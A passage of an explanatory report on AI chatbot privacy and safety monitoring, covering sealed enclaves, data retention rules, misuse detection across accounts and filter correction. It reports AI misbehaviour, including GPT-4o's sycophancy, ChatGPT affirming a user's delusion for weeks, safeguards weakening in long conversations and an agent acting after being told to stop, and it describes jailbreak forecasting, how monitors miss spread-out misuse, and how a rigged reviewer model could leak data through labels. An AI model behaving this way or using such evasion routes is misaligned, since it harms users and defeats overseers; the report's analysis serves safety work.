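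Anthropic's tests missed the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Early complaints looked like the ordinary variation in user feedback, and two more bugs in late August made diagnosis harder. Anthropic also blamed its privacy controls, which kept engineers from "examining the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs" unless users had sent them in as feedback. It did not estimate how many of the 30 days were due to these controls. The fault concerned quality, not safety, but Christakis and Swire's paper has no comparable direct statement from a provider that restricted access to conversations made a fault harder to investigate.

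Even with readable logs, Anthropic would have needed reports from users. It said these reports, which included specific examples and patterns, helped isolate the bugs. InfoQ (2026) reported a similar experience with three later faults in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which neither internal tests nor use by Anthropic's own staff caught.

### A failure that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

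OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the company knew before it launched the update. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. The company launched the update based on the users' positive reactions.

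It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff then spent two days monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Nothing in OpenAI's account depended on searching old conversations, although the company does not say whether anyone read transcripts during those two days. The failure was common, and enough people disliked it that their complaints were noticed. A sealed service could also have received written complaints, changed the instructions and reloaded the old model, perhaps with little added delay.

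A provider with only counts would have done worse. The A/B test relied on totals, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and these were misleading. The update had also added the ratings to the model's training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. When users enjoy a failure, a rising approval rate may mean the failure is getting worse. The useful warnings were comments from expert testers before the launch and probably from users after it.

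OpenAI's remedies included a test for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial for users who choose to give direct feedback. Both would work for a sealed chatbot. But milder flattery may go unreported because it doesn't annoy users. An Anthropic study, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in May 2026, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Measuring these rates requires judging what the chatbot said in each conversation, including those where the user left happy.

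### Counting people in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, which *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reported as a minimum. Some people belong in more than one row.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
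|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The two suicide percentages use different definitions. The percentage of users counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the percentage of messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

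To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs of sensitive conversations and what makes a reply good or bad. Mental-health experts reviewed its definitions, and its systems searched production traffic for those signs. The company warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the results a great deal. It acknowledged in a footnote that its systems wrongly flag some conversations.

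It gives no figures for either kind of error, and the errors could be large compared with the estimates. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would report signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages even if there were none. So the psychosis figure is credible only if people have read enough of the flagged messages to know how many were correctly flagged. An enclave could produce the same count if its operator allowed the total to be released, but unless people had read flagged messages, nobody could tell how many were false alarms.

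None of these signs is rare by the 3/*p* rule. A sample of 2,000 weekly users would have a 95% chance of including someone who had shown signs of suicidal planning. It is harder to learn how the chatbot replies to such people, and OpenAI used several kinds of evidence to do so.

The company estimated that an update on 3 October had cut replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80% in production traffic, which required grading real replies. It also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 model responses, and they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o gave. That review could have used invented prompts instead of users' conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even expert review does not settle what counts as a failure.

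The new tests are the clearest example of what real failures can contribute. OpenAI built them around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025).

| Test | Model of 15 August | Model of 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 27% | 93% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 51% | 98% |
| Self-harm, intent (existing) | 87% | 93% |
| Self-harm, instructions (existing) | 81% | 89% |

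The figures are the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules. The starting scores on the new tests are low partly because the tests were built from known failures, so they don't mean that the August model mishandled 73% of conversations about mental health. But neither new test existed when OpenAI launched that model, and its results on the existing tests showed no sign of the problem.

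Access to logs did not make this quick for OpenAI. In its May 2025 account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it was already researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of its launch process. In August, it wrote that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency, and that it was still developing tools to detect distress. It published the new tests in late October. For at least part of that time, the obstacle was turning a known concern into a test, which more conversations would not have made much easier.

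### Failures that take hours to develop

Some failures appear only after many messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after a long conversation give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time" and did not explain how.

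Users may be badly placed to report this kind of failure. Fortune (2026) described Allan Brooks, who spent more than 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT about what he believed was a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He repeatedly asked whether his ideas were real, and the chatbot repeatedly assured him that they were. Someone in that position has no reason to flag the answers as bad, so a report might come weeks later, after the harm, or never.

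Logs help here because a provider can sort them. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 runs past 200 messages, and the safeguards fail in one in 1,000 of those, or one conversation in a million overall. A provider inspecting conversations at random would need to inspect 3 million, but one that looked only at the long ones would need 3,000. Those would still take 7 hours to accumulate, or 30 days with a 1% sample, but there would be few enough to inspect each one carefully. A sealed system could also sort conversations, since that requires only a message count, but the provider could not read them afterwards.

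Once a provider suspects that long conversations cause failures, it can look for those failures without logs. Two specialists in testing chatbots, Monperrus and Stenqvist, told Psychiatric Times (2026) that harm often emerges through "drift". A chatbot may respond well to a first mention of suicide but give way as the user keeps pushing back, which a single-prompt test would miss. The two recommend repeated simulated challenges. In October 2025 OpenAI reported a new test of long conversations, based on real-world scenarios it chose because they were likely to cause failures. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in such conversations. Real cases presumably made the scenarios more realistic, but a team could have begun simulating long conversations years earlier if it had thought to.

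OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company then trained ChatGPT to connect earlier warning signs with later requests. Safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting scores, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The tests used conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, and a provider without logs could run similar tests.

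Danger can also build up across separate conversations. Someone might describe a grievance on Monday and ask an apparently innocent question about a building on Thursday. OpenAI introduced safety summaries for these cases, which are short factual notes that a specialised model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern arises. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

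Better training would help in Incognito Chat too, but its stateless enclave has nowhere to store a safety summary. A phone could in principle hold the summary and send it back, but the person at risk could delete it.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

A provider can also try to predict rare failures from a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this, developed by a team mostly at Anthropic. A chatbot's answers vary at random, so a prompt that almost always gets a refusal may get harmful instructions once in a million attempts. The team calls that chance the prompt's elicitation probability. After release, much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, which a small test set probably won't include.

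They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that among the highest scores there is a roughly straight-line relationship:

log(share of prompts scoring above *ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

The team fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to much larger numbers of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in 10⁶ attempts, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line implies the same proportional fall with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A chatbot that refused everything in a test of 1,000 prompts could therefore be quite easy to break after release.

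Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were that close. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. Although a factor of ten is a wide margin, a provider could still use such a forecast to judge whether to expect a failure in the first week or not at all.

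More recently, Pernice and Aranguri estimated how often Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, shows rare harmful behaviours, using a thirtieth of the answers ordinary sampling would need. They started with a less safe version of the model, in which the behaviours are common, and worked back towards the safer one by blending the two versions' scores for each possible next word. With a thirtyfold reduction, a failure that would take 3 million sampled answers to see once would need about 100,000.

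Neither method requires users' conversations, so a provider could apply both before loading a model into an enclave. But someone has to define the failure first, so these methods can't find unknown ones. The test prompts also have to resemble what people will ask. Jones and colleagues assume they do, and note that data from a small trial release could help but would not capture changes over time. If conversations are sealed, the provider can't check whether its prompts still resemble what people ask.

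## How is misuse spread over many conversations detected, and who must keep the records?

Someone reading a single conversation can spot a dangerous recipe but would miss the parcel fraud described earlier, because each of the three hundred accounts asks only for a polite text message. Detecting the fraud requires comparing conversations across accounts.

Misuse spread over many conversations can escape notice for several reasons. Someone may split a harmful job into requests that are each reasonable on their own. Someone else may send hundreds of slight variations of a refused request, and each refusal looks like any of the many others that a large service issues every day. A thief with a company's stolen login may ask questions that are odd only because nobody at that company has asked anything similar. Sometimes no person intends any harm. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier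 models* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent (a chatbot that carries out tasks with software tools) that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. The fault becomes clear only when someone compares the instruction with the later action.

To catch any of these, a provider must know which requests belong together and have kept some record of the earlier ones.

### Forty weak clues

Suppose that for every 100,000 honest accounts on a chatbot service, one is preparing to break into computer networks. The odds of misuse, before anyone looks at what an account has asked, are then 1 to 100,000. Suppose also that a certain kind of question, perhaps about how companies arrange their internal networks, is 1.3 times as likely to come from a misuser as from an honest user. (These numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule, each such question multiplies the odds by 1.3, so after *n* of them

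odds of misuse = 1.3ⁿ / 100,000

| Linked requests | Odds of misuse | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 77,000 | 0.0013% |
| 10 | 1 to 7,300 | 0.014% |
| 20 | 1 to 530 | 0.19% |
| 30 | 1 to 38 | 2.6% |
| 40 | 1 to 2.8 | 27% |
| 50 | 5 to 1 | 83% |

A single request proves nothing, but forty from the same account raise the probability of misuse to about 27%. That justifies a closer look at the account but not closing it, because nearly three in four such accounts would be innocent.

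The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, meaning that among both honest users and misusers, people who have asked one such question are no more likely to ask another. But real questions cluster, since a network engineer who asks one question about internal networks will probably ask several more that afternoon. If the forty questions come in ten groups of four, and the last three in each group are just follow-ups, they provide only as much evidence as ten independent requests, and the probability is 0.014%.

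The result also depends heavily on the ratio of 1.3. With a ratio of 1.2, the probability after forty requests is 1.4%, and with 1.4 it is 88%. A provider can estimate the ratio by comparing the requests of confirmed misusers with those of honest users, but it needs readable records of both. A provider without logs therefore has trouble judging how strong each clue is, as well as combining the clues.

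### What breaks the links

If a provider deletes each request after answering it, as under zero data retention, its software has to assess every request alone, at odds of 1 to 77,000. But the provider could add up the clues without keeping the text. It could store one number per account, starting at −11.5 (the natural logarithm of the prior odds), then add 0.26 for each suspicious request and subtract something for each reassuring one. After forty suspicious requests and no reassuring ones, the number would be −1.0, equivalent to the 27% in the table. Even with just a count of blocked requests per account, the provider could spot someone who had sent three hundred variations of the same request, as long as the filter detected the failed attempts.

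A system cannot detect behaviour across time unless it remembers something, according to Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). In the simplest cases, remembering a single number can be enough.

A running score loses information that stored text preserves. The score reflects only the clues that the provider knew about when each request arrived, so investigators who later learn that an odd turn of phrase marks a criminal campaign cannot search old requests for it. The score also omits relations between requests, such as two accounts sending the same message or one request continuing where another stopped. A reviewer checking an alert has only a number to look at.

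Keeping the text for a fixed period solves these problems during that period. A misuser who sends two suspicious requests a day reaches 40 in 20 days, well within a 30-day window. A misuser who sends one suspicious request a day never has more than 30 in the window, so the probability never rises above 2.6%.

Anonymous routing removes the account but leaves the text. A provider that stored every message in readable form could find three hundred near-identical parcel messages by comparing their wording, but it could not tell that forty different questions came from one person. When it does find misuse, it can refuse the request but has no account to suspend.

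Splitting the work between accounts or sessions weakens the evidence in the same way. If four accounts make ten suspicious requests each, the probability of misuse is 0.014% for each account, so all four look honest unless the provider can connect them, for instance through a shared payment card.

Meta's Incognito Chat combines deletion, anonymous routing and separate sessions. A classifier in the enclave could in principle assess forty suspicious questions together if they all came in one session, but if a user split them evenly across four sessions, they would appear to come from four different people.

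A provider can also mistake harmless conversations for misuse by linking them. The staff of a network-testing firm will ask thousands of such questions between them, and under one company account the total will look like strong evidence of misuse. The firm knows why its staff asked, but the provider may not, which is one reason to let the customer review the flags.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, from 9 June 2026 the company required 30 days' retention of all prompts and answers for two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The two share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is available only to approved partners, while Fable 5 is on general sale with extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology.

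The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Organisations with zero data retention had to give it up wherever they wanted to use the new models. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, blocked requests to both models unless the customer had switched on data sharing with the provider.

Anthropic's stated reason was that some attacks become visible only across several requests. It cited "best-of-N jailbreaking" (sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt), state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* added the theft of business customers' credentials, which the company said was hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Anthropic also said analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it was not enough.

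The case for keeping text is stronger for espionage than for repeated attempts or stolen logins. Investigators of espionage may not know what to look for until they have found part of a campaign, and then they need to go back through the text to find the rest. A count of blocked requests would reveal many of the repeated attempts, and changes in the timing and volume of requests might reveal some stolen logins.

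Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes one such operation from Anthropic's September threat report. It targeted roughly 50 organisations. One AI agent assigned parts of the attack to others, and stolen logins carried over from one session to the next. This is good evidence that misuse spread over sessions happens, but weaker evidence for the 30-day rule, because the cases in that report (Anthropic, 2026) involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule does not cover. Anthropic did not say, when it set out the rule or in its September announcement, how many attacks it had caught only by comparing stored requests.

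The rule did not change the provider's review of flags. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one for potential harm, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the limit for flagged text at two years. Reviewers could therefore work out how many flags were right and why the others were wrong, which is the evidence needed for calibration.

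Many businesses nevertheless declined to use Fable 5, according to the same article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private reasoning puzzles, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed the questions. The article also cites an August risk report in which Anthropic acknowledged that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that it could lose business if its rivals did not adopt similar ones.

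It is hard to say how much business Anthropic lost because of the retention rule, since Fable 5 was also expensive. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites July billing data from companies that use Ramp's credit cards. Fable 5 accounted for 8.0% of their spending on Anthropic's models, against 28.0% for the older Opus 4.8. Willison thought this supported the idea that cost had made Fable less popular, but the data don't distinguish customers who objected to the price from those who objected to the retention.

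### Leaving the records with the customer

Anthropic's main rival did not follow. On 19 August 2026 OpenAI said it would go on offering zero data retention to eligible business customers, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's existing checks for these customers examined each interaction by itself. The new system would work across related interactions:

1. The text of prompts and answers stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on its own machines, encrypted with the customer's keys.
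2. Automated software looks through the stored text for patterns of misuse.
3. If it finds one, OpenAI receives a safety signal, a short label with the category and severity of the activity, and decides whether to act against the account.
4. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. If the customer wants to appeal or to help with an investigation, it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text.

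OpenAI's staff do not see a conversation even when the software flags it. The only exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which the company keeps for manual review and must report under US law.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, but whether it published one is unclear. The August announcement remains the main public description of the design, and it leaves out how the software gets access to the text, how long the customer must keep the text, and how often the signals are right.

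On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Customers had told the company that human review of flags was worthwhile because a person can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. But many of them work under rules about who may see legal papers, drug-safety reports and other confidential material, and wanted their own staff to do the review.

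In Anthropic's system, the customer can keep the text in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Software examines a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and sends its flags directly to the customer. Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review, so not every customer will have all three.

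The system entered public beta in November. Pogorelec reported that each detection produces a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can fetch from its cloud storage or load into its usual monitoring tools. The case contains no prompts or answers, so investigators must look those up in the company's own logs. On Amazon's Bedrock service and on Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. Support for Microsoft's platform was still to come.

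According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers may temporarily use Fable 5 and its successors with zero data retention for their own internal applications while they move to the new system. Filters still check each request in real time, but Anthropic has given up the stored text it insisted on in June, accepting some months of weaker detection for these customers. It may have judged that established, identifiable companies pose less risk, or that it would lose too much business if it kept turning them away.

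The table compares the June rule with the two newer systems.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text? | Anthropic, or the cloud company through which the customer uses the model | The customer, in its own cloud account, if it chooses to | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
| Who holds the keys? | The provider; eligible customers can add their own | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer, for text that OpenAI stores |
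| Where does detection software read the text? | In the systems of Anthropic or the cloud company | In automated systems run by Anthropic, Amazon or Google; details not published | Not specified |
| What does the AI provider learn? | The text of flagged conversations, through approved reviewers | Not fully specified; flags go to the customer | The category and severity of each alert |
| Who reviews flags? | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff; OpenAI decides on enforcement from the label |
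| How long is the text kept? | 30 days, or longer if flagged or legally required | Accounts differ | Not specified |

Accounts of Anthropic's newer system differ on how long customers must keep the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* says the 30-day requirement remains and only the location changes. The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. If customers can set the period, one that kept text for only a week would shorten the detection window from 30 days to seven. At two suspicious requests a day, the window would hold 14 requests instead of 60, and the probability of misuse in the worked example would be 0.04% instead of 99%.

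In August, before Anthropic announced its newer system, Gogia told CBINEWS that the companies differed over evidence. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case records with the customer. By November, Anthropic had moved close to OpenAI's position.

### Software still has to read the text

Neither design can detect misuse in text that no person or program can read. Encryption protects a stored conversation, but the conversation must be decrypted before a program can compare it with earlier ones. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" is a different promise from "our systems can't see it", and criticises both companies for not explaining how their software decrypts the data. The article quotes Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff,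 who said only that monitoring would happen through "automated systems we provide to you".

If those systems run on the provider's machines, the provider again holds readable text during the analysis, and customers have to trust its access controls. If they run in the customer's own cloud account, the text can stay there, but the customer then hosts the software that is supposed to monitor the customer's use. An enclave with attested analysis code could in principle reassure both parties, though neither company mentioned one when it announced its system.

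These systems therefore differ from confidential processing as Meta practises it. Staff at the AI company cannot read the conversations, but the customer still has access to a readable copy, which software can re-examine later. Most of the ability to link requests comes from that copy. Without it, the provider would have only the scores or labels it chose to save at the time.

### What calibration loses when the customer reviews the flags

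A customer's security team may be better than the provider's at judging whether flagged activity is misuse. A bank, for example, knows that it hired someone to test its network last Tuesday, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to guess. But the bank's answer helps safety calibration only if it reaches the people who tune the detector.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a routine way for customers to send back their verdicts on flags. Anthropic described how flags reach customers but did not say whether customers report what they conclude. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not use conversation content from the new system to train its models or classifiers, so engineers can't retrain the detector on its mistakes as OpenAI did with its early moderation classifier. OpenAI's customers may choose to send text to appeal or to support an investigation.

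Voluntary appeals would give the provider a distorted picture of a detector's accuracy. Suppose the detector raises 1,000 flags in a month, of which 300 are right. Customers appeal against 10% of the wrong flags, because these threaten their access, but volunteer evidence on only 2% of the right ones, because an insider's wrongdoing is embarrassing. The provider would hear about 70 false alarms and 6 real cases. It would conclude that 8% of the flags were right when the true figure is 30%, and it might raise the detector's threshold unnecessarily.

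The customer could fix most of this by returning one word for each flag, "right" or "wrong", without any conversation text. A thousand such verdicts would give the detector's precision to within three percentage points, at 95% confidence. If the provider also kept the score that triggered each flag, it could work out how precision would change at a higher threshold, but not at a lower one, because nobody reviews conversations that the detector did not flag. Engineers would still not know why a flag was wrong, and customers might apply different standards. Even so, the verdicts would preserve the most useful measurement for tuning the detector, with little loss of privacy. Surprisingly, neither company has said it will collect them.

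Misuse that the detector misses is harder for the provider to learn about. If a bank's own investigation finds that an employee used the chatbot to prepare a fraud, the evidence of how the detector failed is in the bank's logs, and the provider learns of the failure only if the bank reports it. An account with names removed might be enough to build a test for the next version, but a company that has just suffered a fraud may not make time to write one.

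The arrangement also makes it harder to detect misuse spread across several companies. Suppose someone sends ten suspicious requests through each of four customers' systems, perhaps with stolen logins. All forty requests together would raise the probability of misuse to 27%, but the ten in each customer's logs raise it to only 0.014%, so nobody is alerted. The provider could still combine the evidence if its software also exported scores too low to trigger an alert and had some way to tell that the requests came from the same person. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to detect, and Anthropic says that detection requires comparing data across accounts. Neither has explained whether its software can compare accounts that belong to different customers.

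### When the customer is the offender

Customer review works best when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a hospital's login, the hospital wants to know and can change the password within minutes. Review also works reasonably well against a dishonest employee, since the employer has the logs and the authority to question people, although it may prefer to handle the matter quietly.

Sending flags only to the organisation fails if the organisation itself is doing the harm, because the flags warn it that someone has noticed. Anthropic has said that its usage policy and enforcement systems still apply to customers under the temporary arrangement, and that it may withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. It has not said what information it would receive under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards about a customer that ignored its flags.

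OpenAI's design is better on this point, because the company receives a label whether or not the customer cooperates, and can suspend the account. But a label is weak evidence for suspension. If OpenAI suspended every account with a 27% probability of misuse, nearly three in four suspended accounts would belong to honest customers. If it asked for the text first, an honest customer might refuse because the text is confidential, and an offender could give the same reason. OpenAI could wait for several severe alerts before acting, which would spare more honest customers but give offenders more time.

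A dishonest customer might also tamper with the evidence, since whoever controls the storage can usually edit or delete its contents. Neither company's announcement explained how its software would detect this. A provider could keep a fingerprint of each conversation, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word, and check the stored copy against it. This would expose tampering, and nobody could reconstruct a long conversation from the code, but it would not recover deleted text.

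For now, the main protection is probably that both companies offer these arrangements only to eligible organisations. A large bank, for example, is unlikely to sign a contract with Anthropic in order to run a hacking campaign. The risk grows as more companies become eligible. Some of Anthropic's customers also build products on its models and sell them to other businesses. One of them, the programming-agent company Cognition, welcomed the new system because its customers' data and identities would stay with Cognition. In that case, the company that reviews a flag is judging its own paying client. If it drops the client, the model provider may not recognise the same people when they sign up for another product built on the same model.

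Neither system covers consumer chatbots. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that data settings for ordinary ChatGPT subscribers stay as they are, and Anthropic already retains conversations on its consumer plans. Customer-held logs would be hard to extend to a private consumer service because the customer is usually one person. A bank can ask its security team to investigate an employee, but a consumer who received a flag would usually be the person it was about.

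## How much safety work can software do inside the sealed environment?

When a chatbot's customer is one person talking in private, software in the enclave has to do the work that a company's security team would otherwise do. Part of that work is responding safely to the conversation in progress, which a program can do without outside help because it can read the text. The rest is finding out which responses were mistakes and correcting them in the next version, which requires some information to reach the people who build the filters.

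### Protection while the conversation lasts

Suppose someone using Incognito Chat asks how to build a bomb. The language model will probably refuse, because its developers trained it to do so before it entered the enclave. Developers do this by giving a model examples of good refusals to imitate, then reinforcing the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Classifiers provide a second barrier. A high enough score triggers a refusal whatever the model would have answered, so a jailbreak that works on the model may still fail.

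Christakis and Swire explain that developers generally train models to respond to mentions of suicide or self-harm by directing the user to expert help instead of refusing outright. The enclave can do this alone if it only has to show a phone number on the screen.

Alerting another person is harder. Meta (2026) announced in July that it would warn supervising parents if a teenager's chats with Meta AI suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. Incognito Chat hides the user's identity from Meta's servers, so an alert about a sealed conversation would have to come from the phone. The enclave could attach a hidden marker to its reply, which would prompt the app to notify the parent. The white paper on Private Processing describes no such marker.

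The last protection is to stop answering. WRTV's *WhatsApp rolls out incognito AI chats to protect user privacy* quotes Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, as saying that the assistant will try to steer a user towards helpful information, then refuse, and "eventually even just stop interacting with the user completely". Even software with no memory can easily do this within a session by counting the refusals in the history that the phone resends. But closing the app erases the history, so a determined user can probably start again at once. The app could remember the block, or Meta could rely on its daily limit on anonymous tokens, which slows all users equally. Meta has not described any block that outlasts a session.

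These protections have the same weaknesses as in a readable service. Christakis and Swire list four: ambiguous requests, new jailbreaks, role-play that hides a real intention, and conversations that build up slowly to a harmful request. At launch, a sealed chatbot should refuse as well as a readable one with the same model and filters. It lacks human reviewers who could step in, but the larger difference develops later, because the sealed chatbot's provider doesn't find out about mistakes that a readable chatbot's provider would correct.

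### Which classifiers does Meta run?

Christakis and Swire name three safety tools inside Meta's enclave: Llama Guard 2, Code Shield and CyberSec Eval 2. Their source is a Meta page about Llama 3, a 2024 model, but they report that Incognito Chat launched with a newer model, Muse Spark.

Llama Guard 2 is a filter that scores prompts and answers for harmful content, and Code Shield is a filter that checks a chatbot's suggestions for insecure code. CyberSec Eval 2 is instead a set of tests that developers run on a model to measure, among other things, how readily it helps with cyberattacks. These tests can't trigger a refusal in a live conversation, although Christakis and Swire imply that they can.

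Meta's October 2026 white paper names none of the three. It mentions models that classify their inputs, thresholds for integrity checks, and an "integrity database" whose contents it does not describe. One hint of continuity is that Meta built the enclave's front-end program with Llama Stack, its open-source toolkit, which can run Llama Guard. So classifiers very likely run in the enclave, but the published list of them is out of date at best.

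Meta may have good reason to keep the details secret, since an attacker with a copy of the filter could practise evading it. But secrecy also means outsiders can't estimate the filter's error rates by testing a public copy.

### From a wrong refusal to a better filter

If a classifier in Incognito Chat blocks a parent's question about paracetamol for a toddler, Meta does not find out. The classifier will keep blocking such questions until Meta gets evidence of the problem from another source.

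Outside testers are one source of information about a chatbot's mistakes. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, assessed the ordinary version of Meta AI and recommended that nobody under 18 use it. The organisation reports in *Meta AI* that crisis resources sometimes failed to appear even when teenagers explicitly described self-harm. Sealing does not prevent this kind of testing, since anyone with the app can send the same messages to Incognito Chat, but testers find only the mistakes they think to look for.

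Once Meta has evidence of a mistake, it has to get a correction into the enclave. The table compares the steps with those for a chatbot whose provider can read conversations.

| Step | Readable chatbot | Incognito Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Find the mistake | Review a sample of refusals | Wait for a test, a user's report or a similar mistake on a readable service |
| Correct the filter | Retrain on real examples | Retrain on reported cases and invented variations |
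| Register the new version | Not needed | Send its fingerprint to Cloudflare's log and obtain a signature |
| Put it into service | Update the running system | Start new machines, move traffic to them and shut down the old ones |
| Check the result | Review the next refusals | Wait for new evidence |

Registering a new version is probably quick. Meta archives it, submits its fingerprint, and stores the signature that comes back. Meta releases the software to researchers afterwards, so their inspection doesn't delay the launch. Users don't have to update WhatsApp either, because the app already contains the log's public key and rules about which categories of component to trust, and checks each new version against those rather than a list of approved filters.

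Replacing the machines takes longer. The enclave loads its application software once, when it starts, so nobody can swap the program after the hardware has measured it. A new version needs a restart. New thresholds probably do too, because the proofs for logged components enter the machine only at startup. Meta gives no timings, but it releases a new base system every week, so the whole process evidently takes only days.

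Even a threshold, which is only a number, is worth registering. Trail of Bits concluded from its audit that every input the hardware doesn't measure can become a vulnerability. An insider who could secretly change a threshold might, for example, make the assistant refuse whenever someone mentioned a particular subject, then look for unusually short encrypted replies to find those conversations.

Meta can also withdraw a bad version. It publishes a list of revoked components every three hours, and each signed list is valid for 24 hours. In the worst case, a machine that kept presenting an old list could pass the phone's checks for another day, though Meta can redirect traffic sooner. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o after the sycophancy episode.

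The steps needed only because the service is sealed therefore add hours or days, but finding the mistake could add months, and checking the correction could take just as long.

### One label per conversation

A provider could shorten the wait by also putting a reviewer model in the enclave. After the chatbot answers, the reviewer reads the conversation and chooses one label from a fixed list, such as "correct refusal", "wrong refusal: medical", "missed sign of self-harm" or "nothing to report". Only the label leaves the enclave. A simple program discards any output that isn't on the list, so the reviewer can't send out a sentence from the conversation even if a user's message manipulates it.

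Each label chosen from a menu of 16 reveals at most 4 bits of information, because 2⁴ = 16, which is tiny compared with the text. But if the provider can tell that *n* labels came from the same conversation, together they can carry up to 4*n* bits. A ten-digit phone number needs about 33 bits, so nine labels would be enough to transmit one if somebody had rigged the reviewer to do it.

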